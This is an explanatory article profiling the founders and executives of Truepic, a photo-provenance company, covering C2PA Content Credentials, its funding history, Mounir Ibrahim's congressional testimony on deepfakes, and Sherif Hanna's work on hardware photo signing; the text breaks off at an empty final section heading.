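# The people who have led Truepic: founders, executives and advisers

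## Who founded Truepic, and where has Jeffrey McGregor taken it?

Truepic is a software company in San Diego, California, that certifies where photos and videos came from. Craig Stack and the engineer Jason Lyons founded it in 2016, and Jeffrey McGregor, who joined that fall, is its chief executive. With Truepic Vision, a business can ask a customer to take photos or videos in Truepic's camera software, then review them without sending anyone to the site. An insurer can use it to look at a dented car, or a lender to look at a finished repair. Truepic also sells companies a supported version of an open standard it helped create, according to *Trust what you see*, a November 2024 profile and interview from the chipmaker Qualcomm.

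That standard concerns provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a photo, video or audio file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes it. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic formed the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's *News*. Provenance data that follows the standard is called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string that changes whenever the file's contents change, and signs it with a cryptographic key, together with facts such as the time of capture, the device and any editing software. Anyone can later use software to recompute the hash and check the signature, and a mismatch means someone has altered the file since signing. But C2PA does not look for traces of a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) or check facts, as the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust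 in C2PA* points out, so a staged scene can carry a valid signature.

Truepic specializes in controlled capture, which means taking a photo inside its secured camera software. As the photo is taken, the software checks that the pixels, date, time and location are authentic, then seals them into the file. Stack told the San Diego Union-Tribune in 2021 that the control starts "from the instant that light hits the camera sensor", a remark repeated in Biometric Update's *Truepic raises $26M to fight deepfakes and image fraud*. Controlling the camera matters because a signature preserves whatever data it is applied to, even if a user has slipped in an old picture or reset the phone's clock beforehand.

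It is unclear whether Truepic was still on C2PA's steering committee in 2026. C2PA (2024) named it as a member in September of that year, when Amazon joined. In July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved up to the committee but did not list the other members. The text of Truepic's current company page, *Trust what you see*, does not mention C2PA, though this is weak evidence about a committee seat. The company has not dropped the C2PA standard. In October, its head of public affairs, Ibrahim (2026), still pointed to the standard in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* as the way different companies' tools work together.

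### Stack's idea and the first investors

When Truepic launched in 2017, Stack was also co-founder and managing director of Life Credit Co. *Fake Photo Blocker*, from the business-news site Xconomy, lists several kinds of misleading photos that he said gave him the idea for Truepic. A matchmaker insisted on meeting clients in person because their photos did not match them or looked decades old. Craigslist sellers posted fake photos of Super Bowl tickets, and Airbnb hosts misrepresented their homes.

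The 2016 presidential campaign produced more examples, including a doctored picture of Donald Trump with his parents in Ku Klux Klan outfits. In another case, the actress Samara Weaving had posted a photo of herself in stage blood from a television series, and a website passed it off as a Trump supporter whom liberals had attacked. The second photo needed no editing because the lie was in the caption, so a test for editing would have found nothing wrong. A certificate of origin showing when and where Weaving took the picture could have helped a reader who looked it up.

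Truepic raised $1.75 million in seed money from individual investors. Xconomy named three of them:

- Jeff Parker, co-founder of FirstCall and former chief executive of Thomson Financial
- Andrew "Flip" Filipowski, founder of SilkRoad Equity and of the software company Platinum Technology
- William Sahlman, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School and a venture investor

The consumer app was meant to spread the idea, and the income was to come from businesses, which paid by subscription. Stack thought insurance was especially promising, citing an estimate from the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, that fraud in property and casualty claims came to roughly $34 billion.

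Truepic was probably founded in 2016, though some sources say 2015. Xconomy's launch report dated the founding to 2016, as did Truepic (2018), the press release for the company's next funding round, and later Qualcomm. In that release, Stack said that the company began long before manipulated images affected elections. This fits poorly with a 2016 start and with his earlier account, in which the fakes of the 2016 campaign were part of the inspiration. He may have been counting work that preceded the company.

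Sources also disagree about who the founders were. Wellfound, a startup database, lists McGregor among them, and Zonebourse's *Craig Stack* names Stack, Lyons and McGregor as co-founders. The evidence that McGregor was not a founder is stronger. Xconomy reported at the launch that he had joined the previous fall, and Truepic itself gives the title of co-founder only to Stack and Lyons. In an early interview, Kaptur's *10 questions for a founder truepic*, McGregor said he had "partnered with Truepic's founder, Craig Stack". The interview's title may have added to the confusion. Zonebourse's entry also looks out of date, because it still lists Stack as chief operating officer, a post he held in 2018, although he has been president since at least 2021.

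Lyons is a much less visible founder than Stack. Neither Xconomy's report nor the 2018 release mentions him, and the release calls Stack "Founder & COO" rather than co-founder. Truepic was listing Lyons as co-founder and lead engineer by May 2024 and still does.

### How the first app worked

When someone took a picture in Truepic's first app, the app immediately sent it to a Truepic server. The server collected the metadata (data on when, where and how the phone took the shot), saved a copy and assigned a six-digit code. The user could then export a watermarked version showing the code and a web address, and post it to a dating site, a classified ad or a rental listing. A doubtful viewer could visit the address and compare the posted picture with the stored one. Resetting the phone's clock had no effect because Truepic relied on the server's time.

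This arrangement required viewers to trust Truepic's copy, so the company turned to a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which prevents any single party from secretly rewriting it. McGregor described the fuller process in the Kaptur interview and in Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, from around 2018. The phone hashed the image before sending it. The server then stamped the image with the verified time and place, ran automated fraud tests and wrote the hash to the Bitcoin blockchain, all in roughly 12 seconds. To check the location, Truepic compared the phone's GPS position with nearby Wi-Fi signals and barometric pressure.

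At the launch, Truepic promised businesses that they could verify photos "with 100 percent confidence". But McGregor told Digital Trends that "what we saw early on were people taking photos of other photos". A fraudster could find a picture of a damaged Honda online, photograph the screen with the Truepic app and get a new image with genuine metadata. Truepic responded with tests that judge whether the camera is facing a flat surface or a three-dimensional scene. McGregor said these worked "with a high degree of accuracy" but gave no error rate. The original promise held, at best, for changes made after the shutter closed, and could not cover everything that someone might put in front of the lens.

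### McGregor's career and his argument

McGregor came from internet startups. He earned a bachelor's degree in information technology and informatics at Rutgers University, where he also founded his first company, a web agency, according to *Jeffrey McGregor*, his biography at the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences. He then ran Dash, a restaurant payments company. He told Kaptur that Dash was sold to Reserve, a restaurant reservation company, in early 2016, some months before he joined Truepic.

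The size of Dash is unclear. The academy's biography credits it with millions *of* transactions across 50 markets, while McGregor told Kaptur that it processed millions *in* transactions, which could mean a much smaller business. The reinsurer Swiss Re's speaker biography, *Jeffrey McGregor*, matches the academy's wording almost exactly, so the two probably share an origin and should count as one source. Neither biography gives dates for his time at Dash.

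McGregor pitched Truepic early on as a "digital notary". The comparison is apt, since a notary attests to a signature and a date without vouching for what the document claims. But he hoped for much more, telling Kaptur that his team believed authenticated, unaltered images could solve most problems of trust online. He also credited blockchain with making Truepic possible, because people could no longer rely on any single organization to look after data. Blockchain later dropped out of the pitch. In Stack's 2021 explanation, the protection is in the file itself, and a blockchain isn't mentioned.

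His more durable argument is that proving what is real works better than hunting for what is fake. He made it on the podcast The Next Great Thing, in the episode *Jeff McGregor, CEO, Truepic*, which Metacast's *Jeff McGregor, CEO, Truepic* (2023) dates to March 22 of that year. According to the host, Truepic's camera captures, signs and seals the metadata at the moment of creation. A signature made in the camera stays just as useful however good fakes become, while a detector has to keep up with every new image generator. The weakness is that most genuine photos have no signature, so a missing one doesn't show whether an image is real.

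Truepic has never relied on this approach alone. In the 2018 release it said it was developing ways to identify deepfakes from facial features and other properties of an image, and later that year it bought Fourandsix, a maker of image-forensics software. In October 2026 it was again advertising "AI analysis" alongside authentication in its *Newsroom*. Truepic has an obvious use for both, since its customers receive many unsigned pictures.

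By February 2024, McGregor was also talking about labeling synthetic images. When Google joined C2PA's steering committee, he wrote that Content Credentials let people see whether a file is "AI-generated, captured on camera, or somewhere in between". He called the move a critical step toward a more transparent internet and expected the credentials to become more resilient and easier to read as more platforms adopted them.

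"AI is not the problem", he told Qualcomm that November, adding that it had made a solution more urgent. Truepic's history partly supports him, since the deceptions that prompted Stack to start the company didn't require AI, only photo editors, old portraits and false captions. The remark was also convenient for Truepic, because two of its investors, Adobe and Microsoft, offered AI image generators.

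### From the whole internet to the claims department

Truepic announced its next funding round, of $8 million, in June 2018. Dowling Capital Partners and the three seed investors whom Xconomy had named took part. The company had 16 full-time employees and said that people in more than 100 countries had used its technology. Among the customers and partners it highlighted, moderators of Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" interviews used Truepic to confirm their guests' identities, the Syrian American Medical Society to document conditions inside Syria, the Antiquities Coalition to record threatened heritage sites, and Kopari Beauty to take before-and-after pictures. McGregor called the internet "a dumpster fire of disinformation" and said that Truepic intended to fix it.

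Truepic raised the $26 million round in September 2021, seven months after the founding of C2PA. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, led the round, and Adobe, Sony's innovation fund, Hearst Ventures and Stone Point Capital joined. Microsoft and Adobe, which had founded C2PA with Truepic, were thus also funding the company's growth. Truepic claimed about 100 customers at the time, including insurers that used it for photos of accident scenes. Part of the money was for a software development kit, which would let other developers build Truepic's authentication into their own mobile apps. The three rounds add up to $35.75 million, which matches the $35.8 million total on Wellfound, so the database does not appear to include a later round.

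With this money, Truepic pursued its most ambitious projects. In October 2023 it opened a free space on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people could try adding Content Credentials to AI-generated images, and journalists at the news outlet BioBio were using its secure camera for pictures on their website, according to Truepic's *2023 in review*. Its engineers worked with Qualcomm on signing photos inside a phone's processor. In February 2024 it was one of 20 companies to sign the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to combat deceptive AI content about elections. In May 2024, Truepic still looked forward in its *About Us* to a world where "authenticity is an ordinary part of online interactions" and called itself a founding member of C2PA.

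The mission statement on the November 2026 company page is narrower: "Build the definitive enterprise tool for verifying reality in the AI era." The page is written for organizations that want to identify fraud and improve their processes, and the consumer app does not appear on it.

Truepic dropped its larger promise to the public, but the change is smaller than the two statements suggest. The company planned from the start to earn its money from businesses, and Stack's first sales pitch included insurers. The paid product built on C2PA continued that approach. Truepic compared it to Red Hat's version of Linux, where Red Hat sells support and extra features on top of software that anyone can use for free.

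One plausible reason is that the public promise depended on other companies. Content Credentials help a stranger on social media only if every service that handles the file preserves them, and large platforms have commonly removed them on upload. An insurer avoids this problem if it requests a photo, receives it and reads the result in a single system.

Truepic's 2026 announcements almost all concern adding its tools to systems that insurers and lenders already use. In February, the lender Aqua Finance adopted Truepic Vision to verify that projects were complete. Starting in May, claims teams could order Truepic inspections in XactAnalysis and Xactimate, two products of the insurance-data company Verisk. A June agreement with Cotality, a property-data company, covers inspections for home and construction loans. In September, Truepic's authentication became available in Verisk's ClaimSearch,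 and ISB Global Services began offering Truepic's photos and videos to Canadian insurers through its own portal.

Warranty claims are the newest market, and the only one of these for which Truepic gave a usage figure in its headline announcements. In August it said that it had authenticated images for more than 100,000 claims at OtterBox, which makes phone cases, in the first four months, and that each check took less than a minute. That is about 25,000 claims a month, a substantial volume for a company that once put its customer count at around 100. These are Truepic's own figures, and they don't show how many fakes got through or how many honest customers the system flagged by mistake.

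Secure cameras are becoming a standard part of phones. In September 2026 Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro would sign photo data at the moment of capture. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group WITNESS welcomed this. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, had begun building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years earlier, well before Truepic existed. If phone makers provide signing at capture for free, Truepic will find it harder to charge for that step alone, and its connections to insurers' and lenders' software will matter more.

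## How did Mounir Ibrahim come from diplomacy to Truepic, and what has he told Congress?

Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's chief communications officer, was an American diplomat before joining the company. As Truepic came to sell mainly to insurers and lenders, he kept making the wider public case for provenance, and he presented it to Congress three times in 2023 and 2024.

Ibrahim was a diplomat in the State Department's Foreign Service from 2009 to 2017. Tech Policy Press' *Mounir Ibrahim* lists postings in Damascus, Washington, Istanbul, Bogotá and New York, where he worked at the US Mission to the United Nations. It also describes him as a key adviser on Syria to ambassadors and cabinet members. He was in Syria from 2010 to 2011 and at the UN mission from 2015 to 2017, according to the Middle East Institute's *Mounir Ibrahim*. He holds degrees from American University and Columbia and has taught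 part-time at Columbia. In 2013 Diplomatic Courier named him to its "Top 99 Under 33" list of foreign-policy leaders, according to the State Department program TechCamp.

### Damascus and the Security Council

Ibrahim told a House subcommittee in November 2023 that two experiences led to his work at Truepic, according to *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), the House Oversight Committee's printed record of the hearing. In Damascus, at the start of the Arab Spring, he saw attackers beat protesters who were trying to record the violence on their smartphones. Ten years later, he wrote in an essay for the Middle East Institute that news of the first protest reached the embassy as "a quiet whisper" among diplomats that a few young people had run through the Hamadiya market yelling "freedom".

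The second experience was in New York, where he advised two US ambassadors to the UN. Similar pictures from war zones around the world reached the Security Council, and governments and others who wanted to discredit the images simply called them fake.

This is the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Ibrahim and Sam Gregory of WITNESS both cite a paper by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the idea. The liar can succeed without making a fake or finding anything wrong with the picture, as long as the audience knows convincing fakes exist and can't quickly check whether the picture is real. The person who took it then has to prove that it is, perhaps from inside a war zone.

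Ibrahim left the UN mission in 2017, years before anyone could generate a realistic picture from a typed sentence, so the tactic never depended on AI, though better fakes make the excuse more believable. In *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Gregory (2023) reported that the liar's dividend was the most common problem WITNESS found when it analyzed suspected deepfakes. People had brought these cases to WITNESS, so they don't show how common the tactic is overall. A signed photo would have helped a diplomat at the Security Council answer the charge of forgery, though a hostile government could still have said the scene was staged.

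When Ibrahim joined Truepic is unclear. His titles there, in their probable order, have been:

- Vice President of Strategic Initiatives, in undated biographies from Columbia SIPA's *Mounir Ibrahim* and TechCamp
- Vice President of Public Affairs and Impact, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mounir Ibrahim*, also undated, and on the witness list for the 2023 House hearing
- Executive Vice President of Public Affairs and Impact, the title the chairwoman used when she introduced him at that hearing
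- Chief Communications Officer and Head of Public Affairs, by November 2024

Truepic still listed him as chief communications officer in July 2026.

### The House hearing of November 8, 2023

Ibrahim first testified before the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. He said the liar's dividend was one of the biggest dangers, next to nonconsensual pornography, because governments, businesses and individuals now base decisions on what they see online. He offered the C2PA standard as a way to reduce the danger but repeatedly said there was no "silver bullet". He told the members that hundreds of businesses, from the credit bureau Equifax to Ford, used Truepic's controlled capture every day. He also mentioned a deepfake video that Truepic had released that April with the author Nina Schick and the studio Revel.ai. The video carried Content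 Credentials that identified it as AI-generated.

He asked Congress to hold more hearings like this one to educate the public. He praised measures that already mentioned provenance, including the bipartisan Deepfake Task Force Act and President Biden's executive order of the previous week, but did not propose a bill of his own. He also suggested that the government sign its own communications so that people could recognize impostors.

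Most of the members' questions were about sexual deepfakes. Mace asked how to protect women and children from them. Ibrahim replied that the developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could build provenance data and watermarks into everything the models produce, and that police could then trace the images. Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked how police could determine the age of a child in AI-generated abuse material. Ibrahim again suggested watermarks, which he described as invisible marks that law enforcement could decode. Police might learn from a watermark which generator had made an image, but not the age of the person shown.

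Other witnesses saw limits to his approach. Gregory told the subcommittee that provenance matters less for sexual deepfakes, because the victim suffers even when everyone knows the picture is fake. David Doermann, a computer scientist who had run media-forensics research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that people making such images would ignore any rule to label them. Ibrahim partly accepted this in his answer to Burchett, saying that if more developers adopted safeguards, offenders would have to turn to models that are harder to use.

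Eric Burlison of Missouri asked him an easier question, how authentication differs from deepfake detection, and Ibrahim gave Truepic's usual account of the difference.

No member asked Ibrahim how his proposals would affect Truepic's business. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, questioned other witnesses at the hearing and sent Ibrahim written questions. The printed record lists the written questions but does not include their text or any answers.

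### The Senate forum of November 29, 2023

Three weeks later Ibrahim submitted a statement to one of the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized with three colleagues. It is unclear what senators asked him there. In the statement (Ibrahim, 2023, in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*), he makes his most detailed technical argument, explaining why watermarks are not enough on their own.

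People download, compress, edit and repost pictures, often within minutes and on several services. A watermark works well while a picture stays on one company's platform, because that company has the decoder, the software that reads the mark. Other platforms can't read it. If the company publishes the decoder, attackers can use it to strip watermarks from fakes or to add "AI-generated" watermarks to genuine photos, which would help anyone who wanted to deny what the photos showed.

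Digital signatures avoid this dilemma. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, so a social network can verify a credential without being able to forge one. With an open standard, every company also knows where to find the data and how to add its own entry when it edits the file. This is why Ibrahim considers interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together, one of the most important requirements.

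Gregory's testimony supports much of this. He wrote that one company's platform might not detect a watermark from another company's generator, and that users of open-source models can delete the line of code that adds the mark. But he noted that invisible watermarks increasingly survive cropping, filters and compression. Content Credentials are easier to lose, since a website can drop them on upload.

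Watermarks and signatures each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Gregory favored using both for AI content, as did Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who testified beside Ibrahim in 2024. In the statement, Ibrahim objected to using watermarks "on their own", and after the 2024 hearing he wrote that the methods complement each other. His suggestion to Burchett is also consistent with this argument, since police with a private decoder would be using the kind of closed system in which he thinks watermarks work.

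Ibrahim cares so much about social media because credentials are easily lost. He urged platforms that strip data from uploads to make an exception for Content Credentials, because a photographer who adds them wants viewers to see them. He was not alone. In remarks prepared for an October hearing on deepfakes, which the fight over the House speakership had delayed, a witness urged all democratic governments to adopt a policy against stripping credentials, according to Axios' *Speaker fight derails work to combat deepfakes* (2023).

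His case for an exception is reasonable but incomplete, because removing data also protects people who don't realize that a photo contains their location. Even a photographer who chose to sign a picture may later want to post it without the place or time. Gregory argued that any system of this kind must let people redact these details.

Ibrahim conceded two large obstacles. The first is adoption, since an ordinary edit in software that doesn't support the standard can break the chain of provenance. The second, "perhaps larger", is public understanding. He wrote that Content Credentials don't instantly show whether something is true or false, and that people need to learn what they don't mean as well as what they do. He compared them to nutrition labels, which shoppers can read before deciding what to buy. He asked agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education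 to fund research on how to display and explain the credentials, and again asked the government to use them itself.

### Project Providence in Ukraine

Ibrahim's best example of credentials in use came from Ukraine, where the problem resembled the one he had seen in Damascus and New York. Truepic and Microsoft had built a system called Project Providence, which teams there used to take signed photos of war damage. Ibrahim called it the first documentation platform in Ukraine to follow the C2PA standard.

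One user was the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian organization that did work for USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Ibrahim told the forum that the organization had documented the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites over the previous year. He also relayed its claim that Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least 10 investigations using the images.

These figures suggest that prosecutors found the pictures useful. They don't show that a court accepted one as evidence, or that ordinary photos would have been less useful. The project also had an advantage that the Damascus protesters lacked. Its teams went out with the right camera software already on their phones, whereas someone who starts filming when a beating begins will use whatever camera is at hand.

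### The Senate hearing of November 19, 2024

A year later Ibrahim testified before the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, at a hearing on AI-enabled fraud and scams. In his written testimony, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Ibrahim (2024) turned from war zones and elections to people who lack the means to defend themselves. He described deepfake videos that showed school leaders in New York and Maryland making racist remarks. He also cited a survey in 10 countries in which 2.2% of respondents said they were victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted making or sharing it. His figures on business fraud were weaker. He repeated reports that deepfake phishing had grown by 3,000% in a year but did not give the initial number of cases, which is needed to judge how common the attacks had become.

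By then he could cite wider adoption of the standard. LinkedIn, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had begun to use it to varying degrees. Truepic acted as the certificate authority for images made with ChatGPT, vouching for the identity behind the signature.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, the chairman, asked what would encourage more companies to adopt labels. Ibrahim said that industries such as insurance already had a strong incentive because they couldn't operate without trustworthy pictures. Truepic had first offered its app for use with dating sites, home-rental sites and online marketplaces, but Ibrahim said these businesses had not faced the financial incentives or consequences that would make them do more for their users.

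Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about cooperation with allies. Ibrahim recommended shared best practices, through the G7 or G20, and thought the European Union's AI Act might go too far for Americans. He added that social networks could design their algorithms to favor transparent content "without suppressing anything else". This is hard in practice, because a post that moves up a feed pushes others down. Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked who should pay when deepfakes cause harm. Ibrahim said Congress should ask whether social media companies were doing everything technically possible, and if not, why, but he did not say who should pay.

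Several senators worried about cloned voices. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described how an employee's husband got a call in a fake version of their son's voice, asking for money. Ibrahim's later written answers to three senators, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), show that Truepic had little to offer against this. A scammer can play a fake recording into a microphone and get a new file with genuine credentials. Truepic had ways to catch the same trick with photos, but Ibrahim knew of no reasonably accurate method for sound. The company therefore limited its audio credentials to recordings made inside a client's closed system, where the credentials were one piece of evidence among several, and to audio that its makers marked as synthetic from the start.

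His requests would also cost more than those he made in 2023. At the hearing he asked for money for education and research. In his answers to Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, he suggested grants or tax incentives for companies that invest in technology to prevent fraud. He also proposed funds for agencies such as the Small Business Administration and the disaster agency FEMA to adopt it.

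Truepic sells this technology, so such programs could bring it customers. Ibrahim was open about this, and his testimony named Equifax, TransUnion, USAA and other companies that Truepic worked with. Truepic then promoted the testimony on its blog, below a list of decisions that rely on digital content, including insurance claims and banking audits. His commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and Gregory, who runs a human-rights group, also favors provenance standards. But Ibrahim gave the committee no measurements when he said that credentials reduce fraud and speed up claims, and a subsidy should depend on such evidence.

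He also told the senators that he expected the C2PA standard to become a global standard under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2025. In his written testimony, he wrote that C2PA expected approval "in the coming months". It is unclear whether ISO met that timetable. Ibrahim was still promoting the standard in October 2026.

### Who decides whether a photo carries credentials?

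A system that records where and when people take pictures could also help a government find those people. In his 2023 testimony, Gregory warned that governments could use it to collect personal data, expand surveillance and stifle free expression. When Burlison asked him how to authenticate content without creating a surveillance state, he said the data should show how someone made a picture but not identify the person. He thought the law might require labels on AI content in specific cases, but wrote that the use of provenance tools should otherwise always be opt-in.

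Ibrahim took the same position in his statement to the Senate forum three weeks later, though he did not mention Gregory. He wrote that Truepic did not want credentials to be the default for real photos, and that creators should be able to turn them on in an app or a phone's camera, much as they choose portrait mode. In 2024 Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked him whether displaying provenance information should remain voluntary. Ibrahim spoke mostly about adding the information, saying "it is my choice if I want to add content credentials". He said AI companies were different because they could build credentials into everything their systems produce.

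Luján followed up in writing, asking whether platforms should be free not to display the information. Ibrahim replied that it was "essential" for them to pass it on, and that they should always make clear whether a picture came from AI or a camera. He did not say whether the law should require this. Consumer Reports, whose technology policy director had testified beside him, told Luján that it supported a mandate. Ibrahim's comparison with nutrition labels also seems to support one, since American law requires food companies to print them.

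Making credentials optional protects photographers only as long as they can decline without being penalized. At the House hearing, William Timmons of South Carolina suggested that a video without the right metadata could be presumed malicious, and asked whether AI could find and delete such videos. Under such a rule, anyone who wanted their videos seen would have to opt in. Gregory had described a subtler problem, that viewers might distrust a citizen journalist who leaves out credentials for safety while trusting a state broadcaster that signs all its propaganda. Ibrahim's idea of favoring transparent posts in social media feeds could have a similar effect.

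People also have less choice in Truepic's main business. A driver whose insurer asks for pictures through Truepic's camera can refuse, but may then have trouble getting the claim paid. This is far from state surveillance, and the insurer has a legitimate reason to ask. But the insurer decides whether those photos need credentials, and Ibrahim's opt-in principle, which he framed around creators and their phones, does not address that case.

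## What did Sherif Hanna work on at Truepic, and what has he done since?

Sherif Hanna was Truepic's vice president of research and development in 2020, when the company built a prototype phone that could sign photos inside its processor. A Sherif Hanna, very probably the same person, now works on Content Credentials at Google. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every JPEG photo taken with their built-in camera app, whereas Truepic wanted people to choose whether to sign their photos.

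### From 5G to photo authentication

Hanna came to Truepic from Qualcomm, which later partnered with Truepic on the prototype. He had joined Qualcomm in 2012 and was its director of product marketing for 5G mobile technology when he left, according to Fierce Network's *Sherif Hanna, a top Qualcomm 5G spokesperson, departs company*. He had played a key part in unveiling Qualcomm's first 5G modem, and before joining the company he managed touchscreen, USB and other products at Atmel and Cypress Semiconductor. The article doesn't give the year he left, but it mentions that Broadcom's failed takeover bid for Qualcomm, which was in 2018, came earlier that year.

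Hanna was an inventor as well as a marketer. Patent Leaderboard's *Sherif Hanna* lists two patents from Cypress, four from Atmel and three from Truepic. The list is automated and could mix up people who share a name, but these employers match his biography.

Fierce Network reported that Hanna was taking a product management job at Truepic. He was vice president of ecosystem development when he gave an undated radio interview published by the Wharton School's Mack Institute. In October 2020, *Qualcomm announces revolutionary photo and video verification tool* (Solon, 2020) gave his title as vice president of research and development. Qualcomm's podcast notice, *How a New Mode for Smartphone Cameras Can Stop Disinformation* (2021), gave the same title in June 2021. The ecosystem job probably came first, since he spoke in the radio interview as if the work with Qualcomm had recently begun.

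### Why Hanna wanted a coalition

At Wharton, Hanna argued, like McGregor, that proving what is real is better than detecting fakes. He added that a false date, time or location leaves no trace in the pixels for a detector to find. Truepic ran more than 20 tests on each photo, including checks of these details.

Deepfake detection was also unreliable at the time. The Index Project's *Restoring truth and trust online*, which is based on an interview with Hanna, cites Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, where the best entry was only 65.1% accurate. That result is a poor guide to how accurate current detectors are.

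Hanna sometimes claimed too much for the alternative. He told The Index Project that Truepic wanted people to trust that "what's in this photo actually happened", but a signature can't guarantee that if someone staged the scene. He also said that Syrian activists' use of Truepic in 2018 made it very hard for their adversaries to dismiss a video as fake or three years old. A verified date is a good answer to the claim that a video is old, but he did not name a case in which it had settled a dispute.

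Truepic was also solving such problems one at a time. After a 17-year-old got Twitter to verify a congressional candidate he had made up, Truepic worked with Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, to verify more than 1,000 candidates. Hanna wanted technology that could work everywhere instead. He pointed out at Wharton that a photo passes through many companies' products between the camera sensor and the viewer's screen. He planned to bring together online services and the makers of sensors, chips, operating systems, browsers and apps to agree on open standards, because he said the technology would not scale if it stayed proprietary.

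This view was realistic, because a small company couldn't make large platforms support a private format. Solon reported that by October 2020 Truepic was working with Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter on an open standard. C2PA was formed four months later. As Hanna had wanted, its founders included chip designers and an operating-system maker, though Qualcomm was not among them. It is unclear how large a part Hanna played in forming C2PA.

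### How the Foresight prototype worked

On October 15, 2020, Truepic announced Foresight, a version of controlled capture for phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 865 processor. Truepic described a prototype with Foresight built into the phone's own camera app. Taking a photo involved these steps:

1. The user selected a new "Secure" mode in the modified camera app and pressed the shutter button.
2. The image signal processor, which turns the sensor's readings into a picture, sent the image along a protected hardware path. This path bypassed the operating system, so that another app could not insert false data, according to Android Central's *Fake photos and videos are a huge problem*.
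3. Truepic's software in the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor isolated from ordinary apps, sealed the image with a cryptographic signature. The signature also covered the date, time, location and a 3D depth map.
4. The recipient checked the signature. Truepic's certificate authority, a cloud service, vouched for the key behind it.

Truepic also supplied middleware, or connecting software, for Android. The finished file was a standard JPEG with the provenance data attached.

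An ordinary signing app is easier to subvert. It gets its picture from the operating system, so an attacker who controls that system can give it a fake to sign. The attacker might also copy the app's private key and sign fakes on another computer. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022), which describes a prototype built with the phone maker HTC, gives the same reason for keeping keys inside dedicated hardware. Solon reported that Foresight ran in the part of the Snapdragon chip that already protected fingerprints and digital payments.

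A flaw in the protected software or a tampered camera sensor could still produce a false photo with a valid signature, so Truepic and Qualcomm's goal of making the process "unhackable", as Android Central described it, was too ambitious. Protected hardware also can't stop someone from photographing a screen, as Radharapu and Krishna (2024) note. Foresight's depth map could help a recipient spot a photographed screen, but not a staged scene.

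The larger obstacle was commercial, because phone makers had to adopt Foresight and pay Truepic for it. Hanna would not tell Solon which ones were interested. He said phones with the technology would be available in 2021, but Cipriani, writing in TIME, expected them in spring 2022. It is unclear whether any phone with Foresight ever went on sale.

### The later Snapdragon chips

Truepic and Qualcomm next brought the idea to the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a high-end chip, in October 2023. By then they could use the C2PA standard, which had not existed when they built Foresight. Truepic (2023) called the chip the first mobile platform to comply with the standard. Truepic's software could sign both camera photos and images generated on the phone by an AI model. The same week, Leica announced the first camera to attach Content Credentials at the moment of capture, according to Axios' *The fight against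 deepfakes expands to hardware* (2023).

In September 2025, Qualcomm went further and built Truepic's library for signing and reading credentials into the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. McGregor said in the announcement, Truepic (2025), that this would bring Content Credentials to "billions of devices worldwide". One premium chip is very unlikely to reach that many phones, and Truepic did not name a manufacturer planning to turn the feature on. Truepic still described itself as a member of C2PA's steering committee.

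Neither announcement mentions Hanna, who may have left before the first of them. Truepic's technology chief is now Nick Brown.

### The move to Google

Hanna was at Google by August 2024. Truepic's *First implementation of C2PA specification for streamed video*, a newsletter whose news items date it to that month, describes him as "C2PA Product Lead at Google". It quotes him recommending the use of C2PA together with SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated content.

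The newsletter does not mention that a Sherif Hanna once worked at Truepic, and no public biography seems to connect the two jobs. The two are very likely the same person, because the name and specialty match. If so, he changed employers between June 2021 and August 2024.

Hanna's work at Truepic, like the Pixel 10, also deals with what a signature might reveal about a photographer. *System and method for managing cryptographic keys for cryptographically sealing media files* (Hanna, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a patent that Truepic applied for in April 2022, illustrates the danger with an activist called Alice. She posts signed photos on her public profile, then photographs security forces attacking demonstrators and shares those pictures privately. If the police get hold of the private photos, they can compare the public keys in the two sets. A match identifies Alice as the photographer,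 or at least her phone as the camera, even if no file contains her name.

The patent's solution is to replace the signing key often, perhaps every few hours. A signature has to remain valid after its key expires, so a server adds a trusted timestamp to prove that the phone signed the photo while the key was still valid. Photos from different sessions then have different keys, but Truepic acknowledged that anyone could still link photos from the same session.

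Without a network connection, the phone can't reach the time-stamping server. It instead uses a second key, which might last a year, so recipients can't tell exactly when the phone took the photo. Reusing this key would also let the police link all the photos Alice took offline that year. Protesters are especially exposed to this if the authorities shut down the local network.

### How the Pixel 10 signs a photo

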